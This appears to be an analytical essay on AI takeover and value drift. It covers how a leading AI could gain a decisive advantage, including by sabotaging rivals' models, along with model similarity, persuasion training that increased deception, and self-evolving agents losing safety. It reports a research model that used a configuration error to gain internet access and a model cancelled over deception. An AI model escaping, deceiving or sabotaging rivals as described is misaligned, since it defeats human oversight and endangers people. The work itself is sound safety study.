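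This last reason is weaker than Tivy needs it to be, because an institution can do without a proof if it can make failure unlikely enough. The copies, resets and tests that Finnveden and colleagues describe are meant to do that. The point about factions is stronger, since it applies even to AI systems that share ultimate values but have different jobs and budgets. Still, none of the three reasons shows how long a singleton would last. Even one that broke up after a thousand years, which is temporary on a cosmic timescale, would be long-lasting by human standards.

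If Tivy is right, permanent lock-in is also less of a danger, since nobody could achieve it, though people might still do harm by trying. Tivy prefers to make varied successors and let reality select among them, because he has faith that whatever process created us is good. He accepts that the consequences would be terrible, since he expects AI to cause human extinction if it reaches general intelligence. Few people would endorse that, and even Tivy favours slower growth in computing power and continued work to make AI systems careful and open to correction.

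### How many people should hold power

One can object to fixing values too early without sharing Tivy's faith. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) asks how many people should share power over the future after a rapid improvement in AI, and estimates that the best number is between about 10,000 and 1 million. The estimate assumes that the powerholders are as diverse as people picked at random from today's population, and that, under the correct moral view, additional resources add value without limit.

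The simplest part of the model has three kinds of people. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings. "Rivals" want to use the same resources for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves. "Easygoers", by far the largest group, want a good life nearby and don't much mind what happens in distant galaxies. If everyone can bid for space at an auction, the bodhisattvas and rivals buy the distant galaxies cheaply and split them, and the value of the future is the share that goes to the bodhisattvas.

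Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. A small group will probably contain neither, so the distant galaxies go to waste. A large group will probably contain both, and the bodhisattvas get half of those galaxies on average. Forethought also adds "destroyers", any one of whom reduces the total value to zero. The table shows the average result with and without one destroyer per million people.

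| Powerholders | Average value without destroyers | Average value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

With these numbers, the best size is about 27,000. Forethought uses a wide range of possible rates for destroyers and puts the best number at about 10,000 in this part of the model. It gives this result less weight than the others because it doubts that one person could destroy so much.

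Larger groups can also produce shared goods that no member would produce alone. Suppose everyone cares mostly about a private project but also cares a little about some shared good, valuing a unit of it at a thousandth of a unit of their own project. If 1,000 people each give up one unit of their project, each gets 1,000 units of the shared good, which is worth the same to them. With more than 1,000 people, everyone gains. Forethought guesses that the weight people give to shared goods could be anything from equal to their private projects down to a millionth, so the benefit of larger groups continues up to about a million people.

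Powerholders might also think better if they have equals who disagree with them. A dictator surrounded by flatterers and obliging AI systems may never hear a good objection. Forethought thinks most of this benefit comes from going from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred, though increasing the number to about 10,000 could help further by including people with rare but important insights. This part of the argument is the closest to endorsed drift, since it concerns what helps people reflect well.

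The exact figures are not very reliable. Forethought's estimate of how common bodhisattvas are ranges from one person in four to one in a million. People who seize power together are also likely to resemble one another, so a group of 100 might have the moral variety of a much smaller one. Forethought leaves fairness out of the model, and thinks including it would favour an even wider spread of power. Its firmest conclusion is that a takeover by a small group would be especially bad.

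That argument counts against a narrow world authority, but it doesn't support leaving drift alone. The model counts powerholders at one time and doesn't account for the possibility that competition would later reduce their number. It also assumes a good deal of order. Bodhisattvas can buy distant galaxies only if stronger parties respect the sale, and a thousand people can fund a shared good only if they keep their promises. Forethought suggests that the other powerholders could guard against destroyers by demanding verifiable commitments before letting anyone leave the solar system. That rule would work only if it bound everyone who could build a spacecraft.

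## Whether one system will pull ahead, and how many sets of values there would be

All four views concern a world where no AI system can dictate to the rest. If one system pulled far enough ahead, the world would have a single authority whether or not anyone wanted one. Other systems could keep their good values but would have only as much influence as the leader allowed. A club of countries couldn't shut the leader out of markets the leader controlled.

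An AI system has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead over others is large enough for it to take control of the world. Beren Millidge's *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) discusses what a system would need to gain such an advantage. He uses "monotheism" for a future with one ruling AI and "polytheism" for a future with many AIs of roughly equal power. He leans towards expecting many, though he calls his discussion highly speculative.

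### How much a head start is worth

A head start is enough only if the leader's capability doubles in much less time than its closest rival needs to catch up, and the leader then uses that capability to gain control before the rival catches up.

Suppose the leader starts improving itself four months before its rival, and both improve at the same rate once they start. Suppose also that the leader must be ten times as capable as the rival to disable it.

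| | Capability doubles every month | Capability doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's advantage when the rival begins | 16 times | 1.6 times |
| Time the leader needs to be ten times as capable | 3.3 months | 20 months |
| Time left before the rival begins | About three weeks | None |

With monthly doublings, a four-month lead gives the leader a 16-fold advantage. The leader keeps that advantage after the rival begins, but the rival's defences then start improving too. If each doubling takes six months, a four-month lead is far too short.

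Millidge thinks very fast doublings are unlikely. Training a successor commonly takes three to six months, so a four-month lead leaves time to train about one. Each further gain also seems to need a larger increase in resources, and new chips and power plants take months or years to build. If each doubling takes longer than the last, the rival catches up. He allows that an AI might improve faster by rewriting the software around it, or by learning as people do, without a new training run.

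A lead of a few months would probably also be too short to take control by winning elections or cornering the market for chips. A cyberattack could be quick enough. The leader might delete its rivals' models or add small faults to their code that nobody can find.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein express the race between attack and defence as a formula. One AI ends up in control if:

**attack time < lag + defence time**

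Attack time is how long the leader needs to prepare an attack that permanently disables its rival. Lag is how far behind the rival is, and defence time is how long the rival then needs to protect itself. If the lag is four months and defence takes two, the rival is protected after six months, so an attack that takes five months succeeds but one that takes seven comes too late. The lag therefore favours the attacker even when defence is easier than attack.

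Different estimates can reverse the answer. In one example, the lag averages 60 days, attack takes 6 days and defence takes 3, and a single winner is almost certain. With a lag of 15 days and an attack time of 30, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%.

The time each system takes to become powerful doesn't appear in the formula, because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume it is the same for both. The formula can still be consistent with Millidge's emphasis on doubling times, because faster improvement would probably shorten attack and defence as well. If the seven-month attack and the two-month defence each took a seventh as long, the attack would take one month and the rival would be safe only after 4.3 months. The leader would then win a contest it would have lost at the slower speed, because its head start would still be four months.

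Recent evidence suggests that attackers have an advantage in software in at least one respect. Developers often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and an AI model can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, used this method to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Defenders have similar tools. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, a restricted OpenAI model found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox during testing. Breaking into a browser is also much easier than permanently disabling a well-guarded competitor.

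### Why the strongest system might still not win

A leading system might not need a sudden attack if it could outgrow the others. In strategy games such as Civilization, a larger empire has more cities, research and soldiers, which it uses to take more land. Millidge thinks AI systems could keep growing like this for longer than human empires, because they would have less trouble coordinating their parts. But the leader's relative lead would widen only if being larger made it grow at a faster rate. If two systems both grow 20% a period, one that starts twice as large as the other stays twice as large.

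When people play these games against each other, the weaker players usually join forces, because a leader who could beat any one of them can't beat all of them at once. In the example with six-month doublings, two rivals together are stronger than the leader. With monthly doublings, it takes 17 rivals. Millidge therefore expects a few powerful systems in opposing alliances, unless growth is extremely fast or the leader wins at the start.

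This assumes that rivals can add their strengths together, which is truer of some kinds of strength than others. Seventeen ordinary chess players consulting each other won't beat a grandmaster, but 17 small armies may well beat a large one. The rivals also have to notice the threat early and trust one another, while the leader tries to reward some of them for staying out of the alliance. And if AI systems could merge or make binding agreements, the winning alliance might itself become a singleton.

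If the argument holds, the other systems and their owners could stop a would-be ruler without a world authority, but only if they knew how far ahead the leader was. Rules requiring developers to disclose what their unreleased models can do would help them find out, even if each developer stayed free to choose its own values.

Millidge also points out that secure data centres and defences against biological weapons protect people from a rogue AI but also prevent an aligned AI from disabling its misaligned rivals. Many safety measures therefore make a multipolar world more likely, along with the value drift that competition may bring. This is good only if a multipolar world is less dangerous than one dominated by a single AI.

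He also concludes that someone who expects a single ruling AI to be bad has a reason to race even with no hope of winning, because a close runner-up leaves the winner less time to take control. But a runner-up in a hurry may skip its own safety work, which would result in two dangerous systems. Slowing the leader down would close the gap without that risk.

### Where the race stood in late 2026

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and mid-2026, the top position changed hands 17 times and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

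Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead in November 2026 with 174 points, against 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead equals roughly four months of progress. According to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), OpenAI released a successor to Astra eight days after Fable's release.

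The seven-week figure understates how long a company stays ahead, because companies often overtake their own models. OpenAI made four of the first five record-setters on Epoch's list of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. ProPakistani reports that Anthropic took the lead in June 2026 for the first time since 2024. Only a few companies are competing closely for the lead.

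Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are behind them. Epoch AI finds that these models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap in scores was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the lag may be longer by some measures. Even so, rules that bound only the leading companies would only briefly keep others from having comparable systems.

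These short leads favour a world with many systems, but the concentration of computing power could work against it. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. Competing American companies share this advantage of about seven to one, so it would matter most if the American government took control of them or made them work together. New computing capacity is doubling every nine months, which is slow compared with a four-month lead and supports Millidge's point about hardware.

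Chatham House accepts that the United States and China are firmly ahead, but argues that more countries could become competitive because military spending is rising and governments don't want to depend on foreign AI. A fall in AI investment might also shift attention from the largest models to cheaper ones. This would create more competitors in the market, but not necessarily more developers able to stop the leader.

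The most important evidence for a single winner is that AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, study its research for 11 weeks. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and saw no significant bottlenecks ahead, though people were still directing the work.

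Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive, but the pace of progress had only doubled. Either they were overestimating, or their productivity wasn't the main thing holding research back.

The assessment also revealed three unreleased models, whose training runs ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. That is a new model every month or two, although the runs may have overlapped. Competitors comparing public scores wouldn't have seen these models, and would find it hard to form a coalition against them.

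The speed-up would widen Anthropic's lead if competitors couldn't match it. If two developers start level and one doubles its pace, its lead grows each month by a month of progress at the old pace. If the other doubles its pace four months later, the lead stops growing at four months of progress at the old pace, or two months at the new one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer's models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so the difference may not mean that Anthropic is pulling away.

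Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly by arguing that the details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, part of the lead is knowledge that could leak, and a leak would make many systems of similar ability more likely than a single dominant one.

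On the public evidence, several developers are more likely than one to lead in the near future. That evidence is weaker for a world in which AI systems do most of the research themselves, because gains might then come too quickly to spread to other developers through leaks or hiring.

### How alike the models are

Even if no system takes control, there may be far fewer sets of values than systems. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents in the near future, if they run on cheap models. Many would probably be copies of the same few models. Instructions and memories can make copies behave differently, but they still share whatever they learned in training.

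Models from different companies may also be alike. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied more than 70 language models, 25 of them in detail. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto, and collected 50 answers to each. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with identical answers scoring 1. Answers from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

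For comparison, Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests, which scored only 0.1 to 0.2 for similarity. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will share a topic and a format. They found that 20–32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas also scored above 0.8, the original study's main threshold. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity.

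Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and about 80% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Asking in a different way produced more variety. But neither team collected answers from people, who also compare time to a river, so we don't know whether the models are more alike than humans are.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and used the choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. More capable models tended to have more similar valuations, even across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train their models on much of the same data. The models also had similar preferences on 150 American policy proposals.

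This is better evidence of shared values, but a forced choice between two sentences doesn't show what a model would do with money or power, and the models tested are now old. In the cooperation game described earlier, three companies' models behaved quite differently under the same rules, so models may agree about which outcomes are good and still differ in how they treat one another.

### What happens if the systems share values

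AI systems that share values should find it easier to coordinate, because they have fewer goals to reconcile and each can predict what the others will do. This would help them uphold a rule that protects people, but it would also help them work together against human supervisors.

Similarity also changes how values drift, because selection has little variation to act on and a change in transmission can affect every system at once. In the example of 100 systems, selection takes about 12 periods to reduce average giving by a tenth, from 5% of output to 4.5%. If all the givers ran on one model, a single bad update could cause the same reduction in a day.

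Systems that share errors also make poor checks on one another. Suppose n systems each estimate how risky a plan is, and the errors of any two have correlation r. Averaging their estimates is only as reliable as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. If r is 0.1, five systems are as reliable as about 3.6 independent systems, and a million are only as reliable as ten. If r is 0.5, a million are only as reliable as two. The similarity scores above don't measure r.

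Asking the systems about their values may not reveal a shared error. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny such preferences when asked directly. If a second model with the same bias reviewed GPT-4o's decisions, it would probably approve them.

The number of independent sets of values also affects whether many systems are safer than one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. A single ruling AI would then probably be misaligned, but about 10% of a large population would be aligned and could defend human interests. This argument holds only if the chances are independent. If every system has the same values, either all of them are aligned or none are. The table compares one shared set of values with five independent sets, each held by an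 equal number of systems.

| Chance that a set of values is aligned | One shared set: chance that it is aligned | Five sets: chance that at least one is aligned | Five sets: chance that most are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | Over 99.9% | 99% |

If an aligned minority of AI systems is enough to protect people, variety in the systems' values helps no matter how often alignment works. If people need an aligned majority, variety helps only when alignment usually works, and it makes things much worse when alignment usually fails. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a minority might be enough, because people could join alliances as small countries do. They also warn that humans could die as bystanders in a war between AI systems, which would be a reason to want fewer sets of values.

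Governments could get some of the benefit of variety without a world authority. For important decisions, they could require an AI from a different developer to check the first AI's work. But if both developers trained on nearly the same data, the check might be little better than asking the first AI again.

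## Whether competition selects against care for human interests

As long as several developers remain close in ability, their systems will keep competing. The argument for a world authority then depends heavily on its third step, that caring about people makes a system grow more slowly. The assumed gap in growth in the example of 100 AI systems was two percentage points per period, but the real gap could be larger, close to zero or reversed.

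### Machines that build machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines work for people and never compete with them directly, unlike the AI systems that worry Hendrycks. The only danger in this model is that some machines make too many copies of themselves.

Firms use machines and electricity to produce more machines and goods for people. The software in each machine first makes a set number of new machines, then uses any remaining output for goods. It also copies itself onto every machine it makes. People decide how much electricity a machine gets, but they can't change its software.

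Suppose a machine lasts one period and can produce 1.5 units of output. If it uses one unit to replace itself, 0.5 units are left for people. A copying error then creates a machine that makes 1.01 replacements and leaves 0.49 units for people. Its owner loses nothing, because a machine sells for as much as the goods given up to make it. The number of machines of the new type grows by 1% each period, while the number of the original type stays the same.

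If buyers could read the software perfectly, they could pay nothing for machines of the new type. Firms would then have no reason to give those machines the electricity to make extra copies, and the type wouldn't spread. If buyers can't tell the types apart, every machine gets the same price and the same electricity, so the new type takes over. The economy becomes stable only when all output goes into replacing machines and people consume nothing. Electricity is free by then, but this doesn't help people, because software that makes only machines won't make anything else however much power it gets.

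In most real cases, buyers would have some information about how many copies a seller's machine had made, but not a perfect count. In the model, buyers can get a slightly inaccurate reading of that number. Ely and Szentes prove that the economy still ends with people consuming nothing if the reading has any error, however small. A machine that is only slightly selfish gains more from its extra copies than it loses by getting caught.

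Suppose the reading can be off by up to 0.1, and the chance of an error falls steadily to zero as the error approaches that limit. Buyers destroy any machine whose reading is too high to have come from an honest seller. They detect a machine that makes 1.01 copies only when the error is above 0.09, which happens about one time in 200. Its type therefore grows by about 0.5% per period.

The proof doesn't show how long the takeover takes. At that rate, a type that starts as one machine in a million needs about 2,800 periods to become as common as all the others combined. If the readings are ten times as precise, the fastest-growing type gains 0.005% per period and needs about 276,000 periods. If a period is an hour, that is about four months in the first case and 32 years in the second. Better inspection can therefore slow the takeover a lot, even if it never makes the economy permanently safe.

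The result also depends on strong assumptions. If errors of every size up to 0.1 were equally common, buyers would catch the same machine 5% of the time, and its type would die out. The buyers also expect every machine to be honest, so they pay full price whenever an honest machine could have produced the reading. Buyers who had met a few selfish machines would probably pay less for a suspiciously high one. Real developers can also replace faulty software.

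Destroying every exposed machine is already the harshest possible penalty, so the model supports better inspection more than harsher penalties. Shared testing standards could provide some of that improvement in inspection without a world authority.

### Training models to win customers and votes

In Ely and Szentes's model economy, output used to serve people can't be used to build more machines. Experiments can test whether real AI systems face a similar conflict. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over an audience and checked how else the training changed them.

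El and Zou had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to be truthful. Each model wrote two versions of a message, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between them. They then trained the model on the version that most of the 20 preferred. In the more successful of their two methods, the model also learned to predict the reasons the audience gave.

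Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, politicians or articles, and GPT-4o checked the messages for problems. The table shows the results for the more successful method.

| Task | Model | Wins against untrained version | Messages with a problem, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9%, then 1.3% |
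| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3%, then 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.7%, then 7.2%; populism: 26.7%, then 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1%, then 6.4%; populism: 23.0%, then 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7%, then 4.8%; encouraging harm: 1.6%, then 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8%, then 5.5%; encouraging harm: 1.0%, then 1.4% |

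Every problem became more common except disinformation in Llama's posts. Some of the changes were subtle. One trained model added that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The paper's headline figures make competitive gains look more closely tied to deception than they were. The 6.3% gain in sales and the 14% rise in deceptive marketing reported with it come from different trained models, as do the 4.9% gain in votes and the 22.3% rise in disinformation. The largest figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, does come from the same model as the 7.5% gain in engagement reported with it. In that case, the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

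Dishonesty also explains very little of the success in sales. Llama misrepresented the product in an extra 0.3% of its pitches. Even if every one of those pitches turned a loss into a win, they would account for only 0.3 points of its 5.9-point gain. Unless GPT-4o missed many misleading pitches, the rest came from something else, such as a livelier style, which an honest seller could also use. Qwen's pitches became less honest with almost no gain. Dishonesty could matter more on social media, where, by the same reasoning, extra disinformation could explain up to 3.1 points of Qwen's 7.5-point gain.

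So the dishonesty in the sales results looks more like a side effect of careless training than something systems need in order to compete. In the Price equation, this is a change in transmission, because retraining altered what each model did. A side effect can still spread if nobody checks for it, and removing it may worsen performance. El and Zou cite work by Kaczér and colleagues, who found that penalising a model during training for departing from its original behaviour reduced misalignment but also made the model perform worse.

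The results also vary with the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, the trained models won at least as often on average in two of the three tasks, and those trained by the more successful method did so in all three. Misrepresentation in sales rose by an average of 18% and populism by 19%. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harm fell by about 6%.

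El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. But both audiences chose only once and saw only the pitches. They couldn't discover that the case wasn't silicone, return it and avoid the seller next time. Real customers can, though not for every kind of lie, and voters who learn the truth after an election can't undo the result. If AI agents do more of the buying, real markets may become more like the simulation.

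National laws and company policies already address part of this problem. El and Zou note that some of the sales pitches could break American law on deceptive sales. OpenAI also blocked them from training GPT-4o-mini on election material, though they found no similar restriction for sales or social media. A campaign that OpenAI turns away can still train an open-weight model, unless the law applies to the campaign itself.

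### When developers bear a cost for safety

Competition can also change what developers are willing to promise. Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

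Anthropic calls its reason a collective action problem. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Firstpost. Anthropic also pointed to a political climate in which competitiveness took priority over safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

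This is the clearest case of competition weakening a safety commitment, but it isn't selection, because Anthropic was responding to losses it expected rather than losses it had suffered. The policy states that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Believing that care is a handicap can therefore cause drift even if the belief is wrong. Similarly, an owner on Alexander's lake might disconnect his filter because he expects his neighbours to disconnect theirs.

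Anthropic kept some conditional promises. It will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. With leads as short as they were in 2026, this promise may rarely apply. It will also delay if all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. This second promise is useful only if developers can check one another's safeguards, which a shared standard could help them do. The version Anthropic issued in July still had a section on competitors.

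Seven months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. One of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after tightening security and having teams of AI agents try to break out, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It also cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The *New York Times* reported that the model hadn't met safety standards, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026).

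OpenAI gave up a product and up to a month of training, but this doesn't show that it would make a sacrifice purely for the sake of other people. A model that deceives its users is a bad product. One that escapes and breaks into other companies' systems could lead to lawsuits and new laws, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Self-interest, fear of regulation and concern for people would all have been reasons to pause. The pause also didn't stop OpenAI from competing, since it released a successor to GPT-6 Astra in November.

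Anthropic's next decision is harder to explain by immediate self-interest. On 30 November its chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices its builders make. The company paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop future ones. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that no safety incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

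Amodei called the delays costly, but investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 8%, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, which cites the *Financial Times*. That is about $100 billion for a company worth around $1.3 trillion. If investors had thought the delay would badly weaken Anthropic, the price should have fallen. They may have expected customers to value the extra safety, or other developers to slow down as well. But the shares had been trading for only 11 days and had already lost about a third of their peak value, so one day's rise is weak evidence. Any reputational benefit was also limited, since the announcement came amid growing criticism of Anthropic from the AI safety community, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

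Of the three cases, this one looks most like a free choice. Expected regulation may still have played a part, because Amodei also called in his essay for laws that would let regulators block the training or release of dangerous models. A company that already meets such rules loses less from them than its competitors do. Waiting was also easier for Anthropic because a six-week delay uses up only about a third of its four-month lead over GPT-6 Astra, though Astra's successor may have narrowed the gap. A developer that was already behind would have found the same choice harder.

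### How large the handicap looks

How much caring for human interests handicaps a system probably depends on whom its bad behavior harms. If it harms the buyer, care may be only a slight disadvantage or even an advantage, as *The Selfish Machine* suggests, because buyers avoid systems that deceive them. If the harm falls on someone else or goes unnoticed, the buyer has no selfish reason to pay for a better system. For example, a political campaign has little reason to replace a system that wins it votes by lying.

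It also matters whether a delay recurs. A single six-week delay sets a developer back by six weeks, but a waiting period applies to every new model. Suppose a developer trains a new model every 60 days and each one helps to build the next. If its research stopped completely for 14 days after each model, it would produce about five models a year instead of six. The actual loss is smaller, because staff can keep working with the previous model during the wait. But even a small recurring delay lowers the growth rate, and the effect compounds.

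The gaps between developers suggest how widely a rule must apply. According to Amodei's figures, which Mathur reports, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones. An American law could therefore remove most of the disadvantage that careful companies face against their closest competitors. It could also delay all of them by several months before Chinese developers caught up. If it slowed American progress by a tenth and China didn't slow down, a six-month lead would last five years. After that, unless China agreed to a similar rule, American companies would face the same pressure from abroad that they now face from one another.

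None of this measures the growth gap directly. A better test would compare systems that differed only in how they treated people. Real customers would buy the systems and be able to complain and switch, and the test would run long enough to show which systems gained business. Some of the harm would have to fall on outsiders, because the handicap should be largest there. For developers, the best evidence would be how their customers, staff and funding change after a delay that their competitors don't match.

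The tests would also have to be large. With 925 choices, as in El and Zou's test on real people, chance alone can easily produce a lead of three percentage points. Reliably detecting a one-point advantage would take at least 10,000 choices. Yet with a one-point gap in growth, the givers in the earlier example would lose much of their share over 100 periods.

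## Whether values shift when AI systems change and interact

Average giving can fall because givers grow more slowly than other systems, and also because givers can lose some of their commitment when they are copied. Researchers have started to test how much commitment real systems lose, mostly on small models and artificial tasks.

Exact copying could in principle keep a digital mind's values stable, as Finnveden and colleagues argue, but developers rarely leave a copy unchanged. They retrain it, give it a memory, use its output to train a successor, and connect it to other agents. Values can change at any of these steps.

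### Passing the same tests many times

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal call one form of this worry the alignment drift hypothesis. Suppose an AI system goes through a long series of modifications, and its developer keeps each new version only if it passes a fixed set of safety tests. The hypothesis is that the system can still drift out of alignment, because the tests are unreliable and the process selects for whatever passes them.

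Suppose 2% of modifications damage a system's values and tests catch 90% of the damaged versions. Each version the developer keeps then has about a 1 in 500 chance of carrying new damage. The chance that some damage has got through is about 18% after 100 modifications and about 64% after 500.

Running the same tests again doesn't help, because damage that passed them once will probably pass them again. Suppose instead that the developer writes new tests for every version, these have an independent 90% chance of catching any existing damage, and the developer goes back to a sound version whenever damage is found. The chance that the current version is damaged then stays at about 0.2%, however many modifications the developer makes. This estimate is optimistic, because some damage may escape every test anyone knows how to write.

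Developers usually retrain a version that fails until it passes, which may repair its values or may only teach it to pass. Suppose tests catch 90 of 100 damaged versions, and a fifth of those 90 only learn to pass. Then 18 get through after retraining, in addition to the 10 that the tests missed at first, so the tests end up stopping only 72 of the 100.

A developer can miss a steady decline in a system's commitment to a value by comparing each version only with the one before. If every version keeps 99% of its predecessor's commitment, each comparison shows little change, but only 37% is left after 100 versions. Comparing each version with the original would reveal the decline, and so would keeping some tests entirely out of training. A developer can do both without anyone else's agreement, though a competitor that does neither will save some time.

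### Agents that learn from their own work

Modifications can come from the AI system itself as well as from a developer. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves by retraining, building up a memory, making new tools or reorganising how they work. They call this "misevolution" when it causes unintended harm.

In the retraining experiments, models learned by solving programming problems they had written themselves, and all of them became less safe. Shao and colleagues tested two small models every ten steps over 200 training steps and found that safety declined gradually. The decline occurs even when the problems contain nothing harmful. A separate agent that operated a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's score from 59.5% to 62.75%,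 still below its original level.

Memory can have a similar effect without any change to the model's weights. A coding agent built on a large Qwen model worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. Shao and colleagues then gave it harmful coding requests along with those strategies. In another experiment, a program spent 20 rounds searching for a better way to organise an agent's work. The table shows how each agent responded to harmful requests, and how much a simple added instruction helped. The instruction was to treat memories as references for the first agent, and to pay attention to safety for the second.

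| | Before | After | After, with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with memory: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Agent with memory: attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Agent with new workflow: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Agent with new workflow: attack succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow, which looked harmless, made three attempts at each task and combined them. This tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous. If each attempt had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals about 4.8% of the time, which is close to the 5.6% observed. The model's values may therefore not have changed at all, since favouring the most detailed of several answers could account for the drop in refusals.

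Shao and colleagues also gave leading models records of past work in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The records included shortcuts that had earned good ratings. A medical agent whose records showed good ratings for reassuring answers told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. No model acted unsafely without the records, but the average rate of unsafe behavior was 71.8% with them. The rate fell to 51.4% when the prompt described the records as references. Because the researchers wrote the records, these rates don't measure how often real agents would act unsafely.

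In a simulation where a customer service agent collected its own experience, the agent behaved well through round 50, so a test at that point would have found nothing wrong. Between the 50th and 60th rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It inferred that refunds earn high ratings, and its safety collapsed.

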